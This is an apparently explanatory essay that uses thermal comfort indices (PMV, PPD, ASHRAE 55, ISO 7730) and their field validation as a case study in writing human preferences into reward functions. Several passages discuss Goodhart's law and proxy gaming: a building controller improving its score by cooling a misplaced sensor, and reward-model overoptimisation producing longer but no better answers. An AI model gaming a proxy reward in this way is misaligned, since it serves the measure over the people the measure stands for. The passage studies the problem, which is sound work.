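# Thermal comfort indices as a case study in writing human preferences into reward functions

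## What is a thermal comfort index, and why compare it with a reward function?

A thermal comfort index is a formula that predicts a comfort score from the conditions in a room and some assumptions about the people in it. Engineers use these indices to design heating and cooling systems, to assess existing buildings and, increasingly, as targets for automatic control. The best known is the predicted mean vote (PMV), which the Danish engineer P. O. Fanger published in 1970. It predicts the average vote a large group of people would give on a seven-point scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). A companion figure, the predicted percentage of dissatisfied (PPD), is calculated from the PMV alone.

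Thermal comfort indices estimate a state of mind. ASHRAE Standard 55, the main American standard on the subject, defines thermal comfort as a "condition of mind that expresses satisfaction" with how warm or cool one's surroundings are, which is assessed by asking people. The indices use a formula instead because asking is often impractical. A designer cannot ask people who have not moved in yet, and a controller that acts every few minutes cannot keep interrupting the occupants.

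### The six inputs

PMV takes four inputs about the room and two about the person. The room inputs are air temperature, mean radiant temperature, air speed and humidity. Mean radiant temperature is roughly the average temperature of the surfaces around a person, and it explains why a seat beside a cold window feels chilly even when the air is at 22 °C. Air speed and humidity affect how quickly the body loses heat to the air and through evaporating sweat. The personal inputs are activity, measured in met, and clothing, measured in clo. One met is about 58 watts per square metre of skin, the heat output of an average person sitting at rest. One clo is about the insulation of trousers, a long-sleeved shirt and a jacket.

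These six quantities were chosen because they set the heat balance of the whole body. Thermal sensation depends mainly on that balance, as ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025) explains.

Some of the six inputs are harder to measure than others. A cheap sensor gives the air temperature, but radiant temperature and air speed can differ from one desk to the next. Ordinary buildings do not measure what occupants are wearing or doing, so someone types in values for clothing and activity. These two inputs are usually guesses, which can make the result wrong even if the formula is right. In a simulated test of a controller, for example, *Human-in-the-loop* (2025) uses the default settings, which assume an occupant who is typing and wearing sweatpants, a T-shirt and shoes or sandals.

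### The two standards

ASHRAE, a professional society of heating and cooling engineers, first published Standard 55 in 1966, and the current edition dates from 2023. ASHRAE describes the standard's aim as conditions that satisfy a majority of occupants. It offers a standard method, based on PMV, and an adaptive method, in which the comfortable indoor temperature rises with recent outdoor temperature. A fact sheet on the previous edition, ASHRAE's *Standard 55-2020*, sets that majority at 80%, so a building can meet the aim while a fifth of its occupants are dissatisfied.

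As examples of the standard's reach, the same fact sheet lists green-building and wellness schemes such as LEED, WELL and Passive House, ASHRAE's own standards on energy and ventilation, and a reference by the US workplace-health institute NIOSH. Compliance is voluntary unless a legislature makes it compulsory, according to an addendum approved on August 31 (ASHRAE, 2026).

ISO 7730 is the international counterpart, and its title names PMV and PPD. ISO developed it for workplaces, but it also applies to other indoor spaces. It covers only healthy men and women in conditions that depart moderately from comfort. The fourth edition, published in September 2025, replaced the 2005 edition. The main changes ISO lists include a correction to the calculation program and the deletion of text on long-term evaluation, adaptation and diversity. The introduction still includes a warning that ethnic, national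 and geographical differences matter, especially in spaces without air conditioning, but the guidance on them is in a separate technical report. An engineer who uses only ISO 7730 now gets the formula with little more than a reference to some of its most important qualifications.

That calculation program is in a binding annex, so the index exists as code as well as an equation, and anyone can call it from other software. This means that turning a design tool into a machine's target takes very little work. *PIRS* (2026), a proposal for controlling energy use in buildings, calls the index through a Python package named pythermalcomfort.

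### From a thermostat to a reward function

In winter, a homeowner sets the thermostat to 21 °C. The heating comes on when the room falls below this setpoint and goes off when the room rises above it. The thermostat does not maximise anything, and if the setpoint turns out to be wrong, the owner changes it.

Offices often run on fixed setpoints too. The conventional pair is 20 °C in winter and 24 °C in summer, which Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, attribute to ASHRAE 55. (The standard itself deals in combinations of the six factors, so the single number is already a simplification of a simplification.)

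Now suppose the thermostat has to decide for itself how warm to keep the room. It needs a way to score the results, and that score is the reward function. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) contains a typical one. For a single room it comes down to

$$r = -\,\omega\,\lambda_E\,P \;-\; (1-\omega)\,\lambda_T\,c(T)$$

where $P$ is the power that heating or cooling draws and $c(T)$ is the number of degrees by which the temperature $T$ lies outside the range from 20 to 26 °C. The two $\lambda$ terms are scaling constants. The weight $\omega$, between 0 and 1, sets how much energy counts against comfort. At 23 °C the comfort penalty is zero. At 20.1 °C it is also zero, and at 18 °C it is 2.

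On a cold day, the temperature between 20 and 26 °C that maximises this reward is 20 °C, because the comfort term is flat across that range and 20 °C uses the least energy. Whether the controller lets the room get colder than that depends on the weights. In the simplest room model that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues set out, heat escapes in proportion to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures. If the heating is equally efficient throughout, each degree below 20 °C saves the same amount of power and adds the same comfort penalty. If the weighted penalty is larger than the weighted saving, the room settles at 20 °C. If the saving is larger, the reward keeps rising as the room cools, until the heating is off. No value of $\omega$ makes 22 °C score better than 20 °C, even if the occupants prefer it.

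Real buildings are more complicated than this calculation, with sunshine, changing weather and walls that warm and cool slowly. But the calculation shows how much the outcome depends on a few choices in one line of mathematics. This fits what *PIRS* reports about earlier work on heating and battery control, where results were highly sensitive to how researchers specified the reward.

Two families of controller work from scores like this one. Reinforcement learning (RL) proceeds by trial and error. As described by Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, the learning program observes the state of the building, acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total it expects over time:

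$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Model predictive control (MPC) instead starts from a mathematical model of the building. At every step it plans a sequence of actions over a fixed period ahead to minimise a specified cost function, then plans again when new measurements arrive. If electricity is expensive in the evening, an MPC thermostat can warm the house in the afternoon because its model predicts that this will save money. An RL thermostat may learn to do the same after enough real or simulated evenings.

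A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so both methods pose the same problem of what to write down. MPC also lets engineers impose temperature limits as constraints that the plan must satisfy, even when breaking them would lower the cost.

If PMV or PPD replaces $c(T)$, the comfort index becomes part of the reward. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) does this for an office with seven zones. It calculates PPD separately for people who are sitting, standing and walking, and its reward subtracts terms for discomfort, power use and changes in fan mode. PMV was also considered for the temperature-band reward above, but was left out because the testbed lacked the sensors. According to *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026), nearly all RL studies of thermal comfort rely on stand-ins of this sort: population-level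 comfort models, simulated votes or building-level data.

The index can even take the place of the occupant. *Human-in-the-loop* uses PPD, with some noise added, to simulate a person's preferences between temperatures, and the controller succeeds if it finds the temperature with the lowest PPD. This is a reasonable test of a learning method, but it cannot show whether a real person would like the result.

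### Three ways a proxy can fail

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a person or machine optimises in place of the thing they want. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that in most real applications of machine learning the specified objective is only a proxy for what the developer intends, because people find it hard to express high-level goals formally. Thermal comfort is an unusually clear example because it is defined as a condition of mind, while its proxy is defined by a heat-balance formula.

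The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Part of the effect is statistical. If a proxy equals the goal plus some random error, picking the highest scores also tends to pick large positive errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a team that drafts basketball players on height alone and ends up with some tall people who play badly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. When extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme values of the goal, the proxy and the goal become negatively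 correlated among the top scores, and optimising the proxy further makes the outcome worse. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also points out, Goodhart's law doesn't prove that optimising a proxy always ends badly, because the outcome depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

Metrics fail for different reasons, which people often lump together as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimisation can make a proxy unreliable. A coarser division is more useful for comfort indices, partly because some of their failures occur without optimisation.

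The simplest problem is a *poor measure*, an index that is wrong from the start, even in the conditions it was designed for. People in an ordinary air-conditioned office might cast votes that differ from the PMV prediction even though nobody is using PMV to control the building. Detecting this requires surveying people while instruments measure the conditions in the same room.

An *out-of-range failure* happens when a formula that worked for the people and conditions it was fitted to is applied to different ones. ISO's warning about spaces without air conditioning concerns this risk. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to a simple curve that matches the data over a narrow range but diverges from it outside that range. An optimiser can cause this failure by driving a room into a combination of heat, humidity and air movement that the original experiments never covered. The failure comes from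 missing data, so collecting votes in those conditions would allow researchers to repair the formula.

A *broken link* occurs when the controller's actions change what the number means. In a crude example, a temperature sensor sits under an air vent, so the controller cools the sensor and improves the score while the people across the room stay hot. Manheim and Garrabrant give the equivalent example of a teacher who alters the grades.

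Suppose an office manager enters 1 clo all year round, so that in July the index reaches zero at a cooler temperature than people in summer clothes would choose. The occupants are cold and start bringing jackets to work, after which their votes agree with the index. Anyone surveying them would conclude that the formula works, when the votes agree only because the occupants have put on warmer clothes. More data from buildings that aren't controlled by the index would not reveal the problem. To find it, someone has to compare the same occupants with and without the controller, and look at what they are wearing.

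The three kinds of failure are not perfectly distinct, and a single building could have all of them, but they need different repairs. A poor measure needs a better formula, and an out-of-range failure needs comfort votes from people in the missing conditions. A broken link may remain after both repairs.

### Why comfort is a useful case

The first reason for the comparison is that Fanger's formula is far older than most reward functions in AI. Engineers have had it since 1970, long enough to write it into standards, run buildings by it and argue about the results.

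The second is that occupants can be asked. Standard 55 has a procedure for this, which ASHRAE (2026) revised on August 31. For a population of $P$ people, the minimum number of answers is now

$$n = \frac{96}{1 + 95/P}$$

which comes to 50 answers in a building of 100 people and 88 in a building of 1,000. The formula aims at a margin of error of ten percentage points with 95% confidence. Under the old rule, a manager who surveyed all 1,000 people needed more than 350 replies. A survey of the minimum size is blunt, and could not reliably tell a building with 80% of its occupants satisfied from one with 75%. But it is cheap, and it checks the index against the thing the index is supposed to predict. ASHRAE has also added an optional question on whether people generally feel colder or hotter than others do, partly to find those who might benefit from a heater or fan of their own.

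Such checks are harder to run on the reward models used to train AI systems. Developers fit these models to human judgements, then use them as the reward when training another model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the hypothetical case of a reward model that learns to favour longer answers because they tend to be more informative. Training another model against it then produces longer answers that are no better. It is harder for people to judge those answers than to say whether they are cold.

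There are obvious reasons to doubt the analogy with AI. Engineers wrote PMV by hand, with six inputs anyone can inspect, whereas a reward model is a large learned network. A building controller has few settings and can change a room's temperature by only so many degrees, which limits how far it can optimize a flawed score. The people in the room can also put on a sweater, open a window or complain to the manager. Some of these differences probably make flawed scores easier to cope with in comfort control, so a failure there might be worse elsewhere, and a success might not transfer at all.

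## How were people's votes turned into an equation?

PMV has a physical part and a statistical part. The physical part calculates how much heat a person's body gains and loses in a given room. The statistical part comes from 1,396 people, most of them students, who sat or exercised in climate chambers (laboratory rooms with controlled temperature, humidity and air movement) and voted on how warm they felt. Most of the votes came from experiments that Ralph Nevins, Fred Rohles and Press McNall ran. Fanger spent 1966–67 under them at Kansas State University, according to the National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2007).

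### The heat balance of a comfortable person

A person at rest produces roughly 100 watts of heat. To stay at a steady temperature, the body has to lose heat at the same rate. Some of it passes through the clothing and leaves by radiation to the walls and convection to the air ($R + C$). Some leaves with water vapour that seeps through the skin ($E_{dif}$), and some with evaporating sweat ($E_{sw}$). The rest goes out with the breath, which is warmer and moister than the air the person inhaled ($Q_{res}$). In a steady state,

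$$M - W = (R + C) + E_{dif} + E_{sw} + Q_{res}$$

where $M$ is the metabolic rate and $W$ is mechanical work, which is close to zero in an office. Every term is in watts per square metre of skin.

Balance isn't the same as comfort. Someone who is shivering can be in balance, and so can someone drenched in sweat. Fanger therefore treated balance as necessary but not sufficient, as *Finding the temperature people actually want* explains, and looked for the bodily state that goes with comfort. He took measurements of skin temperature and sweating from people who considered themselves comfortable at various levels of activity, and fitted a straight line to each. The documentation of the building simulation program EnergyPlus, EnergyPlus' *Occupant Thermal Comfort*, gives the two lines as

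$$t_{skin} = 35.7 - 0.028\,(M - W), \qquad E_{sw} = 0.42\,(M - W - 58)$$

Someone typing, at about 70 W/m², is comfortable with skin at 33.7 °C and sweat carrying off 5 W/m². For someone walking slowly, at 120 W/m², the figures are 32.3 °C and 26 W/m². So people working harder are comfortable with cooler skin and more sweat.

Fanger put these two lines into the heat balance and published the resulting comfort equation in 1967. Its solutions are the combinations of the six inputs at which a person is in heat balance and has the skin temperature and sweat rate of a comfortable person.

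Most rooms don't match those combinations exactly, so Fanger needed a measure of how far off they were. His measure, the thermal load $L$, is the heat the body produces minus the heat it would lose in the actual room if its skin temperature and sweating stayed at their comfort values. $L$ is positive when there is surplus heat and negative when there is a deficit.

Suppose a typist wearing 1 clo of clothing sits in a room where the air and walls are at 22 °C, the relative humidity is 50% and the air moves at 0.1 metres per second. *Influence of the Thermal Environment on Occupational Health and Safety in Automotive Industry* reproduces the equation with all its coefficients. For this room, the equation gives heat losses of about 12 W/m² by vapour through the skin, 5 by sweat, 7 by breath and 44 by radiation and convection. These losses add up to 68 W/m², and the typist produces 70, so the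 load is about +2.

### From a load to a vote

We can calculate a heat load, such as 2 W/m², from physics, but only people can report how warm it feels.

In the chambers, the experimenters fixed the clothing and activity and controlled the conditions, so Fanger could calculate the load on each group. *A larger statistical basis and a wider application area of the PMV equation* (Roelofsen, Jansen and Vink, 2021) retraces how he then related load to votes. He had data for four levels of activity: sitting still at 58 W/m², and exercise at 93, 123 and 157 W/m². For each level, he had a line relating the average vote to temperature. He converted temperature into load and found how steeply the vote rose with load where the average vote was zero, which gave him four slopes.

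The slope for seated people was much the highest, which means that a given surplus of heat bothers people more when they are sitting still. The other three points were less tidy. They seemed to show the slope falling and then rising again, but Fanger thought a steady fall "more probable" and drew an exponential curve instead. He ran it through the seated point because far more people had contributed to that one. Multiplying the curve by the load gives

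$$\text{PMV} = \left(0.303\,e^{-0.036M} + 0.028\right) L$$

At a metabolic rate of 70 W/m², the bracketed term is 0.052, so a load of 10 W/m² gives a PMV of about 0.5, halfway from neutral to slightly warm. An average adult has 1.8 square metres of skin, so this load amounts to 18 watts of surplus heat. The same load gives a PMV of 0.66 for someone sitting still and 0.32 for someone walking slowly.

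The votes set only the slope of this scale, not its zero. PMV is zero where the load is zero, which depends on the heat balance and the measurements of comfortable people. The conditions in which people in a chamber vote neutral are therefore a fair test of the physical part, and the results for seated people are encouraging. Rohles later ran a larger experiment with 1,600 students, whose votes Fanger did not use for PMV. Roelofsen and colleagues calculate that at 25.6 °C, the line through those votes is at −0.09 and PMV is 0.01. The match is worse for active people. At 123 W/m², McNall's subjects voted neutral at about 17 °C, while PMV reaches zero at about 19 °C.

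The slope has held up less well. Fanger measured it near neutral and the formula applies it everywhere, so errors grow with distance:

| Temperature (seated, 0.6 clo) | Average vote, from the line through Rohles's data | PMV |
|---|---|---|
| 15.6 °C | −2.81 | −3.49 |
| 22.2 °C | −1.00 | −1.13 |
| 25.6 °C | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| 30.0 °C | 1.12 | 1.58 |
| 36.7 °C | 2.93 | 4.04 |

The last PMV falls outside the voting scale, which stops at 3. ISO 7730 recommends using the index only between −2 and +2, though Roelofsen and colleagues cite several studies that have used it outside that range.

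They also found two possible slips in Fanger's handling of McNall's data. At 93 W/m² he seems to have used the line for men and left out the one for women, and at 123 W/m² his line has a different intercept from McNall's. When they repeated the derivation with the same physics, but replaced Nevins's subjects with Rohles's and removed the two slips, the multiplier for a seated person fell by almost a quarter, from 0.066 to 0.051. The lower figure isn't necessarily right, but the third digit in Fanger's coefficients suggests more precision than the experiments could support.

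### Who voted

Published accounts give the number of subjects behind Fanger's model as either 1,296 or 1,396. Both figures are correct, because the PPD formula is based on 1,296 people and the PMV formula on 1,396. The breakdown below combines figures from the 2021 paper and its sequel on PPD, Roelofsen, Jansen and Vink (2022), *A larger statistical basis and a wider application area*.

| Experiment | Used for PMV | Used for PPD |
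|---|---|---|
| Nevins: American students, seated | 720 | 720 |
| Fanger: Danish students, seated | 128 | 128 |
| Fanger: elderly Danes, seated | 128 | 128 |
| McNall: American students, exercising | 420 | none |
| Rohles: American students, seated | none | 320 |
| Total | 1,396 | 1,296 |

The PPD total can be checked against Fanger's original table of votes, which Mayer (1997), in *A new correlation between predicted mean votes (PMV) and predicted percentages of dissatisfied (PPD)*, reprints. The numbers of subjects at its 13 temperatures add up to 1,296. The four warmest rows, from 28.9 to 32.2 °C, lie above the range Nevins tested and hold 80 people each, which accounts for the 320 from Rohles. (Rohles had 1,600 subjects in all, but published the full results after Fanger's thesis.)

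In the Kansas experiments, groups of five men and five women wore a standard cotton-weight uniform of 0.6 clo, stayed in constant conditions for three hours and voted. Nevins covered temperatures from 18.9 to 27.8 °C and relative humidities from 15 to 85%. In Rohles's experiment, each person experienced only one set of conditions, so nobody compared one room with another.

About 91% of the people whose votes went into PMV were of college age. *Forty years of Fanger's model of thermal comfort* (van Hoof, 2008) describes the model as based on college-age students and meant for steady conditions in air-conditioned buildings in moderate climates. Practising engineers, however, want a method for every kind of person and building.

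In a paper for the National Bureau of Standards' *Thermal Analysis-Human Comfort-Indoor Environments* (1977), Fanger reported that identical experiments had found no difference in comfort conditions between Americans and Danes, young and old, or men and women. But those comparisons held clothing and activity constant, and he noted that residents of old people's homes are often less active and that women may tend to wear less clothing. In his view, such differences change the formula's inputs and don't require a new formula. That is reasonable if whoever runs the building knows the inputs and if the standard figures for them suit everyone, but it is doubtful that the standard metabolic rates suit women.

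### From a vote to a percentage dissatisfied

PMV predicts an average, and people in the same room vote differently. Fanger wanted to know how many of them would be unhappy at each average vote, so he counted everyone who voted −2 or below, or +2 or above, as dissatisfied. At each temperature he worked out the percentage on the cold side and the percentage on the warm side. He then smoothed the results into two curves and added them together:

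$$\text{PPD} = 100 - 95\,e^{-\left(0.03353\,\text{PMV}^4 + 0.2179\,\text{PMV}^2\right)}$$

| PMV | PPD |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| ±0.5 | 10% |
| ±1 | 26% |
| ±2 | 77% |

The curve is nearly flat around zero. Moving PMV from 0 to 0.2 adds less than one percentage point to PPD, while moving it from 1 to 2 adds about 50. ISO 7730 uses this curve to grade rooms. *Fundamental Aspects of Thermal Comfort*, a Delft University of Technology course text by Itard and Bluyssen, lists the PPD limits as below 6% for category A, up to 10% for category B and up to 15% for category C. These correspond to PMV values within about 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 of neutral.

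At its lowest point, where the average vote is zero, the curve still shows 5% of people dissatisfied, 2.5% because they are too cold and 2.5% because they are too warm. This result is for people in matching uniforms doing the same thing, and their dissatisfaction was inferred from extreme votes, yet the 5% is often quoted as the share of people whom no building can satisfy.

Rohles's complete results follow the curve only roughly. When the average vote was −1.0, 45% of his subjects voted cool or cold, while the formula predicts 26%. On the warm side, 38% were too hot at an average vote of 0.8 but 26% at 1.1, as Roelofsen and colleagues tabulate. A hotter room should not leave fewer people too hot, so chance affects these numbers a good deal, with only 80 people tested at each temperature. The gap at −1.0 looks too large to be chance alone. Over most of the range between −2 and +2, the formula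 predicts fewer dissatisfied people than Rohles found.

### How much the assumed clothing and activity matter

Return to the typist at 22 °C, and suppose that nobody knows what the occupants are wearing or doing. The full equation gives these results for the same room:

| Assumed activity | Assumed clothing | Load (W/m²) | PMV | PPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing (1.2 met) | 1.0 clo | +2 | 0.10 | 5% |
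| Sitting still (1.0 met) | 1.0 clo | −5 | −0.35 | 8% |
| Typing (1.2 met) | 0.5 clo | −15 | −0.80 | 19% |
| Sitting still (1.0 met) | 0.5 clo | −23 | −1.52 | 52% |

Half a clo is roughly the difference between office clothes with a jacket and light trousers with a shirt. With the same sensor readings, the room could be in the best ISO category or could displease half its occupants, depending on two numbers that somebody typed in.

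Larger changes in activity have larger effects. At 22.2 °C and 0.6 clo, Roelofsen and colleagues give a PMV of −1.13 for a seated person, 0.00 at 93 W/m² and 0.55 at 123 W/m². The comfort equation also shows how far the ideal temperature shifts with activity and clothing. Itard and Bluyssen use Fanger's diagrams to get an ideal temperature for a seated office worker of 23.5 °C in winter with 1 clo and 26.5 °C in summer with 0.5 clo. Someone in winter clothes doing physical work at 120 W/m² would be comfortable at 15 °C.

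Hasan, Alsaleem and Rafaie systematically varied the inputs in *Sensitivity analysis for the PMV thermal comfort model* and concluded that clothing and metabolic rate have the most influence on PMV, although engineers usually ignore them or assume they are constant. Engineers look both up in coarse tables, which take some care to use properly. *Thermal Comfort*, an introductory booklet, advises adding the insulation of an upholstered chair to that of the clothes, and averaging a person's activity over the past hour because the body warms and cools slowly.

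Havenith, Holmér and Parsons (2002) found in *Personal factors in thermal comfort assessment* that the standard methods for estimating metabolic rate are too imprecise to sort buildings into classes 0.3 PMV units wide. If so, an engineer usually can't tell whether a room belongs in category A or B, even with a perfect formula.

### Standard effective temperature, the main rival

In addition to its six inputs, PMV's load calculation assumes that the skin stays at its comfortable temperature. In a cold room the skin cools, so the body loses less heat than the formula predicts. ESRU's *Thermal comfort models*, a guide from the building-energy group at the University of Strathclyde, calls this constraint the model's major limitation. It matters little near neutral, where the real and assumed skin temperatures are almost the same, and more as conditions become less comfortable.

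Standard effective temperature (SET) avoids that assumption. A. P. Gagge and colleagues at the John B. Pierce Foundation, a laboratory at Yale, developed it from a model of the body as a warm core inside a layer of skin. The model places the body in a given room and calculates how blood flow, sweating and shivering respond minute by minute, typically for an hour. It then gives the final skin temperature and skin wettedness, which is the fraction of the skin that sweat would have to cover to produce the calculated evaporation. The model includes wettedness because skin temperature changes little once people start to sweat, which makes it a poor guide to discomfort in the heat.

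SET is then the temperature of an imaginary room, at 50% humidity, in which a person in standard clothing would end up with the same skin temperature and wettedness. A fan or a thin shirt lowers SET if it has the same effect on the body as cooler air, so SET is useful for comparing rooms that differ in several ways at once. But SET doesn't show whether people find a room comfortable, so a designer still needs votes from experiments to decide which values are good. The user also has to supply clothing and activity, so the problem of guessed inputs remains.

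### The value judgements in the formula

Some of the choices behind PMV and PPD were about physics or statistics, and better data could correct them, while others were decisions about what counts as a good room.

One assumption is that the best vote is zero. ASHRAE defines comfort in terms of satisfaction. In his National Bureau of Standards paper, Fanger quotes this definition but then explains it as neutrality, meaning that a person would not know whether to ask for warmer or cooler surroundings. The wording of the votes made this change harder to notice. The middle option on the scale Rohles used was "comfortable", and Roelofsen and colleagues convert those votes to zero on a scale whose middle option is "neutral". The derivation doesn't test whether people want to feel neutral, although this can be tested.

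The threshold for dissatisfaction is another. Someone who votes "slightly cool" counts as satisfied. Fanger's reason was that, in earlier work by Gagge and colleagues, people first expressed real discomfort further out on the scale. That work related sensation to comfort using the votes of three people. (Itard and Bluyssen write that Fanger's subjects also reported whether they were satisfied, but Fanger's own definition and Mayer's account of the data both contradict this.)

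Moving the threshold by one point greatly changes how many people count as dissatisfied. At 24.4 °C, 3.8% of the people in Fanger's table voted cool or cold and nobody voted warm or hot, so the rule counts 3.8% as dissatisfied. Including those who voted slightly cool would raise that to 26.3%. Mayer's laboratory asked about 100 people directly whether they were dissatisfied with the cold, and their answers fitted this wider definition. The lowest achievable level of dissatisfaction was about 15%, at an average vote slightly warmer than neutral. Those experiments were on draughts, which can annoy someone who feels neutral overall, and few of them took place in warm conditions, so 15% is not a reliable replacement for Fanger's 5%. They still suggest that his threshold is too lenient on the cold side.

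Fanger's curve also makes warm and cool errors equally bad. PMV appears in the PPD formula only as a square and a fourth power, so −0.5 and +0.5 get the same score. Mayer, however, found more complaints on the cool side. In winter, a room at −0.5 takes less energy to heat than one at +0.5, so a controller that minimises energy use and PPD together will tend to keep the room slightly cool. In summer it will tend to keep the room slightly warm. Both effects can occur without anyone choosing them.

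Finally, Fanger had to decide whom to please when people disagree. He chose to make the largest possible share of the group comfortable, and wrote that this is "exactly what should be aimed at" when many people share a room. Each person counts once, however uncomfortable they are, so a vote of "cold" adds no more to the number of dissatisfied people than a vote of "cool". A manager who cared most about the coldest person in the office would choose a warmer room, even if they agreed with Fanger about heat transfer.

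## How well does the index predict what occupants report?

In 1987 researchers took a cart of instruments around ten office buildings in the San Francisco area. Over a winter and a summer they made 2,342 visits to 304 workers. At each visit the worker filled in a questionnaire about how warm they felt, their clothing and their activity, then stepped away so that the instruments could measure conditions at the desk. Brager (1992), in *Using laboratory-based models to predict comfort in office buildings*, compared the answers with PMV. On average the workers felt neutral at 22.0 °C in winter and 22.6 °C in summer. PMV predicted 24.4 °C and 25.0 °C, which was 2.4 °C too high in both seasons. Even at the temperature that satisfied the most workers, about 12% were dissatisfied, compared with the 5% that PPD predicts.

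Brager thought that differences in chair insulation might explain part or even all of the gap. Laboratory subjects sat in string chairs with almost no insulation, while an office chair covers a fifth to a quarter of the body. Later figures suggest that chairs explain less than half of the gap. Rupp, Kazanci and Toftum (2021), in *Investigating current trends in clothing insulation using a global thermal comfort database*, calculate that for someone wearing 0.5 clo at 23 °C, a standard office chair raises PMV by 0.22 and an executive chair by 0.31. Warming the room from 23 to 26 °C raises PMV by 0.90, so these chairs have the same effect as warming the room by about 0.7 to 1 °C. The best-padded office chairs, however, insulate twice as well as the executive chair in this calculation.

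Ten buildings in one mild city might be unusual. Humphreys and Nicol (2002), in *The validity of ISO-PMV for predicting comfort votes in every-day thermal environments*, used ASHRAE's worldwide collection of field studies instead. To test for bias, they subtracted PMV from each person's vote and averaged the differences. They counted PMV as unbiased if the average was within a quarter of a scale unit of zero.

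PMV was free of serious bias over the whole collection, but its errors varied systematically with each of its inputs and with the outdoor temperature. In individual buildings, with or without air conditioning, PMV often differed markedly from the average vote. These errors can cancel out over the collection, since a building where PMV is one unit too high offsets another where it is one unit too low. The cancellation doesn't help the occupants of either building, because a controller runs one building at a time. Humphreys and Nicol concluded that the standard could be "seriously misleading" as a guide to comfort in buildings.

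### The largest test

ASHRAE's second database is much bigger, with 107,583 records from more than 50 field studies. Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV*, found 56,771 records in it that had both a sensation vote and a PMV. They rounded each PMV to the nearest of the seven points on the scale, and it matched the vote 34% of the time. The average error was 1.02 scale units, and $R^2$ was 0.08, so PMV accounted for 8% of the variation in votes.

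They also averaged the votes in each PMV category, which is closer to how Fanger meant the index to work. The line through those averages is

$$\text{average vote} = 0.41 \times \text{PMV} + 0.16$$

If PMV were right, the slope would be 1. On this line, the average vote is about 1 (slightly warm) where PMV is 2 (warm), and about −0.7 where PMV is −2 (cool). PMV is nearly right around neutral, but further out it overstates how warm or cool occupants feel.

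Cheung and colleagues then split the database by climate, building type and ventilation, which gave 47 overlapping sets of records, some too small to use. Accuracy was 35% in air-conditioned buildings and 34% in naturally ventilated ones, and it was lowest in homes, at 25%. The slopes varied much more. Temperate-climate classrooms with both air conditioning and natural ventilation had the best slope in the study, 0.84, but an accuracy of only 29%. Air-conditioned offices in continental climates had an accuracy of 40% but a slope of only 0.15. PMV was therefore more accurate in the offices, where it hardly followed the votes, than in the classrooms, where it followed them most closely, so there must be something odd about the accuracy score.

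### What a constant guess would score

Most of the oddity comes from how common neutral votes are. Of the 56,771 people, 23,035 voted neutral, so always guessing "neutral" would be right 41% of the time, compared with 34% for PMV. Based on the published counts, that guess would also have a smaller average error, 0.89 units compared with 1.02 for PMV.

This also explains why a score can look good in tightly controlled offices. If the temperature hardly varies, PMV is usually close to zero, as are many of the votes, so they match whether or not PMV can predict how people would respond to a change.

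Cheung and colleagues made a different comparison, with a model that uses only air temperature. When they chose the boundaries between "cool", "neutral" and so on by engineering judgement, the model was right 35% of the time. When a machine-learning method chose them to maximise accuracy, it was right 43% of the time. That sounds like a win for air temperature over a formula with six inputs. However, the second version predicts "neutral" for everything from 18 to 30 °C, which covers most occupied rooms. It is only slightly different from the constant guess and scores only two points higher. (Cheung and colleagues offered it as a demonstration that simple models can compete, and did not propose it as a replacement for PMV.)

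A constant guess is useless for control because it gives the controller no signal to heat or cool, whereas PMV at least rises when people feel warmer. For choosing a target, the slope and the position of neutral matter more than the percentage of votes predicted correctly, and PMV has problems with both that a base rate does not explain.

Researchers still overlook this comparison. In *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models*, Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues (2026) re-examined cohort models, which predict a new occupant's thermal preference from the votes of similar people. The original study had reported gains without testing the models against a trivial guess. Hirsch and colleagues made that test on half a year of data from 20 people in the original study and on four weeks of new data from 72 others. Always guessing the most common answer did as well as the cohort models. On a score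 that gives rare answers equal weight, the models did worse than random guesses made in roughly the same proportions as the actual answers.

### From sensation to acceptability

The database has no votes on satisfaction, so Cheung and colleagues compared PPD with the share of people who called their conditions unacceptable. They did this in two ways, first grouping people by how warm they said they felt and then by how warm PMV predicted they would feel. Subtracting the gaps they report from PPD gives these approximate percentages:

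| Point on the scale | PPD | Unacceptable to people who voted this | Unacceptable to people for whom PMV predicted this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold (−3) | 99% | 78% | 27% |
| Cool (−2) | 77% | 41% | 24% |
| Neutral (0) | 5% | about 5% | 23% |
| Warm (2) | 77% | 53% | 30% |
| Hot (3) | 99% | 79% | 66% |

Fanger's curve predicts dissatisfaction reasonably well when the actual vote is known. It is close for people who feel neutral and within eight percentage points for those who feel slightly warm or slightly cool. For votes further from neutral, it overestimates dissatisfaction. Most people who voted "cool" still found their conditions acceptable.

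The results are much worse when PMV is used to predict the vote. Between predicted cold and predicted neutral, PPD falls from 99% to 5%, but the share of people who objected falls only from 27% to 23%. On the cool side, a controller could therefore greatly improve its PPD score by heating the building while barely reducing the number of objections. Objections rose steeply only in conditions that PMV predicted to be hot.

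Some of the gap may come from the change of question, since "unacceptable" and "dissatisfied" mean different things. But both comparisons used the same question, and the fit was far better with real votes, so Cheung and colleagues attribute most of the error in PPD to PMV.

### How much of the error comes from the formula?

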